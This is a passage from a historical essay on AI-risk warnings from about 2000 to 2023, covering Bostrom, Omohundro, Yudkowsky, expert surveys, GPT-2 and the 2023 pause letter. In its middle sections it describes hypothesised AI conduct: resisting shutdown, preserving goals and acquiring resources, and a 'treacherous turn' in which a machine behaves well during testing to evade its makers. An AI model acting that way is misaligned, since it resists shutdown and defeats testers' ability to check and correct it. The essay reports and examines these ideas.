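This is a good criticism of Joy's claim of inevitability, but the examples don't quite fit his fear. A country can change its rules after an accident like Chernobyl, whereas Joy worried that the first accident could be one nobody could undo. Brown and Duguid also argued that Malthus, who predicted famine, and H. G. Wells, who predicted that technology would crush society, had helped to prevent those futures by warning of them. If so, warnings can look foolish later because they worked, and a society that learned to ignore them would lose that protection. Brown and Duguid ended by thanking Joy for raising the alarm.

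Their reply on robots was mostly about timing. They called the worry "premature", because robots could not learn "in any significant way" and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. This was a reasonable description of 2000, though progress since then has made most of it outdated. The argument gave no reason to think that a machine with those abilities would be safe.

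Then the market fell, and Joy thought Sun needed larger layoffs than its chief executive wanted, as he recalled in an oral history recorded in 2011 and released by the Computer History Museum (2022). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, thousands of people began writing about what a small group could do with technology, but they were writing about airliners. The argument about self-copying machines continued mainly among nanotechnologists. By 2004 Eric Drexler, who had coined the term "gray goo" for such machines devouring everything, wished he had never used it. Joy moved into clean energy. He said in 2011 that the dangers in his essay were still there, but that most people saw them as "abstract threats" and he found working on policy depressing.

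The crash had not tested his argument, but it ended the mood in which a computer executive could draw a large audience by talking about 2030.

### The modern argument

In the same year as Joy's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer of about 20 who was active on the futurist lists, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build superhuman AI quickly. Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right. Over the next few years he decided that this was a mistake, since a machine can be very good at reaching its goals even if those goals are bad, and the institute turned to making AI safe. Readers could take the reversal as a sign of honesty, or as a reason for doubt, since he had been just as sure of his earlier view.

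Three papers from these years contain most of the modern case.

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, even a trivial one. A machine built to make paperclips might turn the whole earth into paperclip factories. It would be too powerful for anyone to correct later, so its makers have to give it the right goals at the start.
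- Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. A capable machine will try to stay switched on, keep its goals unchanged and gather resources, because each of these helps with nearly any goal. Even a chess robot would resist being unplugged, since it can't win games when it is off.
- Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that people wrongly picture artificial minds as resembling their own. A machine that improves itself might pass human ability too fast for anyone to react. Researchers therefore need to know how to make it safe before they know how to make it powerful.

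Bostrom's paperclip machine resembles Wiener's overproducing bottle factory, except that it is intelligent enough to stop its owner from closing the plant. Vinge's story of the prisoner left unexplained why a machine would try to escape. Omohundro argued that a machine would have reason to escape if it could do its job better outside, even if it did not value freedom for its own sake.

To explain why the change might be sudden, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor. Suppose each improvement that a machine makes to itself leads on average to k further ones. If k is below 1, the total that follows from a single improvement, counting the first, is

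1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, is 0.9994, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements, but if k is 1.0006, it never stops. A researcher watching the machine would see almost no difference between the two cases beforehand, so a runaway could arrive without much warning. Like Good's argument, this does not establish how large the gains would be.

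None of the three papers reported an experiment, and no program at the time could have been used for one. The papers also did not all argue for delay. Bostrom thought a safe superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology, which was a reason to want it early. Good had said something similar in 1965.

Even so, the warnings attracted some money. In 2005 Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute, with Bostrom as director, to study existential risks, his term for threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Peter Thiel, a wealthy investor with unusual interests, began supporting the Singularity Institute in 2006. The sums were small, but they are some evidence against the idea that warnings gain backers only when AI is in fashion. Neither Oxford nor Thiel needed the AI profession to agree.

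### The AAAI panel

The profession gave its own opinion in 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose 1984 panel had produced the term "AI winter". He told *The New York Times* that sooner or later the field would have to make some kind of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati". He and Bart Selman of Cornell led a panel whose 25 members, listed by AAAI, included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. Also on the panel were Margaret Boden, the cognitive scientist who wrote about the meeting at Villa Serbelloni, and David Waltz, who had published one of the few forecasts of human-level AI before 1993. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, nineteen of them met that February at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules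 for genetic engineering.

Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was. The group that dealt with these questions also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

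The interim report contained little of that explanation. Horvitz and Selman wrote that progress in AI had been "relatively graceful", and that researchers themselves found its pace somewhat disappointing. This argument addresses only timing. The panel's terms of reference cited Good and Vinge, and the report named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the representative of the utopians. The report did not discuss Bostrom, Omohundro or Yudkowsky, and none of them was on the panel.

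The experts were also less united than the summary suggests. David McAllester chaired the group on pace and control. *The Singularity*, a July 2009 post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes him as certain that computers would eventually outthink people, and as saying it could happen within a couple of decades. He described the crucial step as an "AI chain reaction", a picture much like Yudkowsky's.

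Newspaper readers got a different impression again. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) ran on the front page, with a picture of a robot at a power socket and the caption "Servant now, master later?" It opened with scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress and debating limits on research. Further down, the reporter explained that the scientists had generally discounted superintelligence and were worried about criminals, autonomous weapons and jobs. Two days later, *New Scientist* ran a story with a headline about the worst that could happen. The panel had set out partly to calm people, but the coverage caused alarm about the danger its members thought least likely.

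Mitchell went into the panel thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and came out wanting to speak up about a different issue, the amount of data that computers collect on people's lives.

### What the low season did to the argument

The lack of impressive AI products in these years may have helped the argument. Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had none to point to, so they had to reason from what a goal is and what a capable machine would do with one. Someone who thought in 2008 that human-level AI was a century away could still accept Omohundro's paper in full. Its argument didn't depend on a date, so later disappointments could not discredit it in the way the passing of 1967 had discredited Simon's forecasts.

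The argument was more closely tied to hype than this suggests. Yudkowsky's institute had taken its name from Vinge's forecast, and Kurzweil was a star speaker at its annual conferences. AI researchers who heard the warning usually heard it alongside promises of immortality. Horvitz told *The New York Times* that technologists were replacing religion, with ideas that resonated with "the Rapture", the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. The comparison is unfair as a reply to a paper about chess robots, but understandable given how often the warning and those promises appeared together.

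The lack of expert critics did more damage. All three papers tend to describe a machine that consistently pursues a definite goal. This idea had support within the field too, since Russell and Norvig's textbook put the "utility-based agent", which acts to get as much as possible of whatever it values, at the top of its ranking of intelligent systems. But several members of the AAAI panel worked on programs that learn from examples, and nobody explicitly writes a goal into such a program. They could have asked how such a program would acquire a goal, whether the goal would be consistent, and how anyone could find out what it was. Those are hard questions for the argument, and answering them in 2009 would have improved it.

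The panel called for research into ways to verify what complex systems will do, which is close to what Yudkowsky was asking for, and a joint programme would have cost little. Instead, most AI researchers knew the warning from films and from Kurzweil, and its supporters kept refining it mainly among people who already agreed.

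## 2012 to 2021: deep learning brings the warnings back

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

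A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training compares the network's answer with the right one and expresses the size of the mistake as a single number, the loss L. It then moves every weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as the weight rises, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers already knew this method in the 1980s, but the Toronto team also had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics processors, chips made for video games that are good at this arithmetic too. "Deep learning" means using this method to train networks with many layers. Arthur Samuel had chosen the features his checkers program used, but the Toronto network learned its own as training adjusted its 60 million weights.

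Google bought the three researchers' company in 2013. In January 2014 it paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind, a London company whose program had learned to play Atari games from screen images. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) described companies outside technology branding themselves with AI and "vast sums of money" going into start-ups.

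### Bostrom's book

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Much of its argument about machines and their goals came from his 2003 paper and from Omohundro. The book added what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", the idea that a weak machine whose goals conflict with its makers' has good reason to behave well until it is too strong for them to stop.

This would undermine the obvious way to check a machine, which is to test it first. The odds that a machine is safe after it passes a test are

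odds after = odds before × P(passes, if safe) / P(passes, if unsafe)

If 90 percent of safe machines and 10 percent of unsafe ones pass a test, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is safe by nine. But an unsafe machine that recognises the test and behaves safely during it will pass as often as a safe one, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The argument requires a machine that can plan around its testers. Nobody had one in 2014, but the argument does not depend on predicting when one would be built.

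Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict one precisely. Dafoe and Russell later quoted this passage against his critics in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom did use surveys of researchers, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Bostrom thought the respondents gave too little weight to later dates.

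He also compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb that gives off "a faint ticking sound". That image is easier to remember than a disclaimer, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* opens with it.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, with endorsements from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Bostrom's 2003 paper had made much the same case to a tiny audience. A book reaches more people than a conference paper, but the AI boom probably contributed more to the book's popularity, even though its argument did not depend on rapid progress. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, he said, to keep an eye on AI, and no such company had existed in 2003.

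### Famous names and an open letter

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and suggested that governments should oversee it. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

Many people took this to mean that the machines were nearly here. That month, two advocates of safety research tried to correct them in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Both expected human-level machines to arrive later than AI scientists tended to predict. They wanted safety research to start because they thought it would take several decades. If the machines are 50 years away, preparation that takes 40 years can wait another ten, but preparation that takes 60 should have started ten years ago.

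Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates had never worked substantially on AI. It instead cited Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni thought the popular fear of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy", since a program can be very good at a task without choosing its own aims.

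By then, AI researchers had signed a statement of their own. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American charity, published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Hawking, Musk and Bostrom. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), a blogger's account of the controversy, also lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures in deep learning, as well as Etzioni and Eric Horvitz, who had led the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. The letter said that AI systems must do what people want them to do, and did not mention extinction. Someone who thought a machine takeover was absurd could still sign it, so the signatures show that safety research had become respectable, but not that the signatories shared Hawking's fear.

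Musk then gave the institute $10 million. In July it announced about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The grants were small by the standards of the boom, but much of the money went to university computer scientists, unlike Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute. In December Musk helped found OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

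### Mars and the Luddites

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in March 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell answered that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a version of Russell's answer in which he says a better comparison would be moving everyone to Mars without considering "what we might breathe, drink, or eat once we arrive".

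Russell's answer shows why the problem might matter, but Ng also doubted that anyone could usefully work on it yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposing safety mechanisms for human-level AI to designing airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". This is the best argument for waiting, but the next few years only partly supported it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs by asking people which of two short video clips of the programs' behaviour they preferred. The technique came out of safety research, and OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. But Christiano's team had working neural networks to experiment on, so their success also supports Littman's view that safety research needs a real system to study.

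In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with support from technology companies, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, after a public vote. It named Musk and Hawking among them, although Musk was building self-driving cars and had just helped found an AI laboratory.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected other names that critics had used, including "crypto-religious", "technophobic" and "AI weenies". He in turn compared the most dismissive critics to climate change deniers, but conceded that nobody could test superintelligent machines that did not exist.

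### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni was a more serious critic who had co-written a 1994 paper on preventing software agents from doing harm. He also had a professional interest in the dispute. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up Etzioni's institute partly to counter the message that AI could threaten humanity.

In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. The survey used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied. The percentages come from AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, and the numbers of fellows are calculated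 from them.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon," a category that combined the last two rows and included 92.5 percent of the fellows. One fellow had commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump.

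Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and had not meant that AI was safe. Most people who expect severe climate change to take decades still consider it dangerous, and Dafoe and Russell argued that the same reasoning applied to AI. Michie's 1972 poll had already suggested that some specialists thought a takeover was distant but a real risk.

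They also argued that the two surveys were consistent. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level machines to reach 50 percent, so most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed could be expected to put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Bostrom had also asked about danger, and more than half of the respondents from his list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

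Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's inference, but their own evidence was thinner than they made it sound. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers had answered, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Of Bostrom's 170 respondents, the largest group (72) came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Those respondents were likely to think AGI achievable. Dafoe and Russell also wrote that, to their knowledge, none of Turing, Wiener, Good or Minsky had ever called superintelligent AI imminent. But in 1962 Good had guessed that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978, only 16 years later.

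In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for printing the comparison with Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, and said that scientists should assess the risk using data, as he had tried to do. He did not answer the objection that he had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether they feared it.

### What researchers say when asked about danger

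A larger survey in 2016 asked about both. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people answered. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines, without help, would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers evidently had no settled view of the timing. When Grace's team instead asked some of the respondents about the automation of all occupations, which is nearly the same thing, the date was more than 70 years later.

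The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The survey also summarised Russell's argument that a very capable machine with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous. About 70 percent thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 percent put it among the most important in the field. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 63 percent said working on the problem now was less or much less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8 percent said it was more valuable. The blog interpreted this to mean that researchers found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. If so, most of them accepted the conditional claim but used the timing claim to set it aside.

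Grace repeated the survey with nearly identical questions. The date for even odds was 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to *2022 ai expert survey results*. It moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants from six publication venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for one version of the risk question, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The more worried half must therefore have averaged at least 27 percent. Between 2016 and 2023, the date for even odds moved 14 years earlier while the typical estimate of the danger hardly changed, which suggests that researchers treat the two as separate questions.

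Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says in response that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. That is good evidence that activists did not inflate the number. It also means many respondents were guessing about something they had hardly considered, so the figure is better evidence that researchers do not rule out catastrophe than of how likely catastrophe is.

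Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still relies on the 2023 date, and the 2023 results remain the latest that are closely comparable. Newer surveys use different questions. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, with a response rate of about 4 percent. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises their answer as "not". This doesn't contradict Grace's results, because a researcher can put extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation. In a survey launched in April 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time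 at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison with 2016, but few people who considered the problem a low priority then would have been expected to ask for a halt.

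### Thirty years of newspaper articles

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured how the press had covered AI. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from the more than three million articles the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns it expressed from a list that included losing control of AI.

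Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988, as the expert systems market was collapsing. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most associated with AI articles from 2010 to 2015.

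This is the clearest evidence from the period that fear of losing control rises with the standing of AI, though the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. A paragraph counted if even one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different concern, military uses, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that concern. They also trained a program to find fear of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and saw a similar rise, so the trend is probably not limited to one newspaper.

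Fast and Horvitz found that journalists and Reddit users mentioned fears of dangerous AI more often. They concluded that more of the public believed such AI might soon be possible, but their data don't show this, because people can mention a fear without sharing it. One of their examples is the 2009 front-page article about Horvitz's own panel, whose members mostly thought loss of control unlikely.

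### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs, often fluently and sometimes nonsensically. OpenAI withheld the full network, which had 1.5 billion weights, and released a version less than a tenth of that size.

In the announcement, OpenAI said that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It also wanted AI researchers to start discussing when to publish such models, before more powerful ones arrived. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, although none of its stated reasons involved a machine escaping control.

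Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear, hyping its work and preventing others from reproducing it. LeCun asked whether people should stop having babies, since any new human could also spread fake news. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before the announcement, which made the charge of publicity-seeking easier to believe. In March it created a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI benefited from attention, but it could also have been worried about spam.

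OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August two computer science graduates also announced that they had built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November, reporting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but had not found that any had done so.

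Sceptics took this as proof of a false alarm, and "too dangerous to release" became a standing joke, which critics revived when companies restricted access to new models in 2026. OpenAI's defenders replied that caution had delayed the release by a few months and had given researchers time to study the model. Both sides made too much of the November report. For most of the nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence of what an immediate full release would have done, and it cannot show that the delay prevented anything. The episode did hurt the credibility of later warnings, because most people remembered the headline, which was much stronger than OpenAI's claim.

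### Missed dates and a winter that did not come

The worst forecasts of the decade were about cars.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will have access to self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels for taxi services in 2021 | Ford missed the date, and the company developing its system closed in 2022 |
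| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none that year |

Musk was also the most famous person warning about superintelligence. His missed predictions about self-driving cars were a good reason to ignore his dates for AI, but not much reason to reject Bostrom's argument, which Musk had only recommended. The cars also showed that a learning system can perform well on most roads for years before anyone should trust it to drive unsupervised, which does not reassure people worried about controlling AI.

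In February 2020 Etzioni proposed "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching, such as fully self-driving cars. He saw no reason to worry until these signs began to appear. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *new article from oren etzioni*, objected that AGI might arrive soon after they did. Etzioni's proposal was still an improvement on his poll, because it named events that would change his mind.

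By then several writers expected a new AI winter. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in a long critique that deep learning needed too much data, coped badly with unfamiliar situations and could not reason reliably. In May the researcher Filip Piekniewski wrote that a winter was "well on its way", citing self-driving cars as a main example. In January 2020 the BBC asked whether one was about to begin. Chauvet saw a pattern of success, philosophical criticism and stagnation that returned "almost to the clock" every 30 years, in 1958, 1988 and 2018. But the criticism he dates to 1958 is Dreyfus's RAND report, which appeared in 1965, so the first gap was 23 years.

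Talk of an AI winter did little harm to the credibility of people warning about superintelligence. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, note that academics had written little about the subject for many years. In October 2019 Russell, whose standing did not depend on self-driving cars arriving on time, published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about controlling machines more capable than people. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it "crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about.

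OpenAI, meanwhile, had found a reason to expect more progress. In January 2020 its researchers Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks of many sizes to predict text and found that, with enough data and computing, the loss L fell smoothly as the number of weights N grew:

L(N) ∝ N^(−0.076)

Each doubling of the network cut the loss by about 5 percent, with no sign of levelling off in the range tested. The formula does not predict what a network with a lower loss can do, but it gave OpenAI a reason to pay for a much larger one. In May it announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could attempt new tasks, such as translating or correcting grammar, when its instructions included a few examples. That November DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins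 with about the accuracy of laboratory experiments.

Private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021, to about $93.5 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. GPT-3 still had several of the faults on Marcus's list, such as making up facts and failing at simple reasoning, but investors were willing to pay for it.

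## 2022 to July 2025: ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the charge of hype

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its language model was a modest improvement on models that programmers had been using for months. OpenAI had trained it further on people's ratings of its answers, put it behind a simple chat window and let anyone use it for free. By one estimate it had 100 million users within two months. Most of them had never seen a machine write a passable essay on request, so the modest technical improvement that winter led to a much larger change in the public's idea of what AI could do.

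GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and was a bigger technical advance. OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of test takers.

### Ten weeks of warnings

Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories were to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter listed propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people as risks.

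By 5 May the pause letter had 27,565 signatures, some of them false ones that pranksters added after an early leak. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed. So did Gary Marcus, who had spent years arguing that deep learning was overrated, and Bart Selman, who had co-led the 2009 AAAI panel that dismissed fears of losing control of AI. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT questioned 37 signatories and summarised the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many had not expected a pause or even wanted one, and extinction was not their main worry. They agreed that companies were releasing systems nobody understood, with too little testing.

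On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. The argument about what such machines might do was the one Bostrom and Russell had been making for years, but it had seemed less pressing to Hinton when he thought the machines were decades away.

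The third warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Eric Horvitz, the other leader of the 2009 panel. Meta's leaders did not sign, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the fear of AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous".

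People who thought an AI takeover absurd could sign the 2015 open letter, but they could not consistently sign the extinction statement. The statement contained no date or policy, however, so a company could endorse it and still start training a larger model.

### What governments did

Governments responded faster than they had to any earlier warning about AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement almost word for word to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

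Two days later Britain opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to do the testing. Bengio took charge of an international scientific report on the risks.

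The declaration was not binding, and the testing was voluntary. Even so, government laboratories now had staff and budgets to study a warning that Donald Michie could not get £4,000 to study in 1972.

### Does fear sell the product?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's inflated claims. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) applies the idea to software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. Someone who warns that such software will manipulate the masses has accepted the seller's claim that it can read emotions, which the science does not support. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass manipulation, but campaigners got further by arguing that the software does not work and harms the people it judges.

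Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, made the same complaint about the pause letter in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. The letter called AI "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that exams designed for people are a poor guide to what a program can do at work. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, Vinsel himself accused both enthusiasts and the letter's backers of "feverish visions" far from what businesses could reliably do with the tools.

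In *Afraid of AI?* (2023), the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant explained how fear could bring in money. A frightening product gets talked about, and people try it. More importantly, OpenAI hoped to sell to large companies, and managers buy automation when they fear that competitors will get it first. Merchant also thought that anyone truly afraid of a product would not build it into a search engine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended early release as a way for the company to make mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low", which is a reason to release a weak system early but not to hurry the next one.

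The description of GPT-4 was hype in this report's sense, but the letter's argument did not depend on it. On the question of whether the letter fuels hype, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) falls back on a conditional claim. It concedes that machines as capable as people might not arrive soon, but says the consequences would be profound if they did.

The charge of hype fits some of the people who gave warnings much better than others. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bengio and Russell had no chatbot to sell. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, though their company had as much to gain as its competitors from seeming to own a dangerous technology. The pause letter's request to stop training would also be a strange way to advertise a model in training. The charge is more plausible for Musk, who registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks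 before the date on the letter and was getting it started during the six months of the proposed pause. OpenAI's executives are harder to judge, because they had talked about catastrophe since long before they had anything to sell and continued once it was good for business.

It is unclear whether the warnings increased investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the money made people worry. The order of events supports this, since Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. The warnings may have attracted more investment, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Critics have continued to make the charge of hype. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' alarms were part of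 a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### Rules that would shut out rivals

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models. Critics saw a familiar tactic, in which a leading firm welcomes rules that it can afford and newcomers cannot. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects versions of this argument. One is that regulators who are frightened of something only a few companies understand will let those companies write the rules. Another is that companies can look responsible by asking for regulation of future superhuman systems while the products they already sell go unregulated.

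The suspicion was reasonable, and the way to check it is to see how the companies behaved when someone proposed an actual rule.

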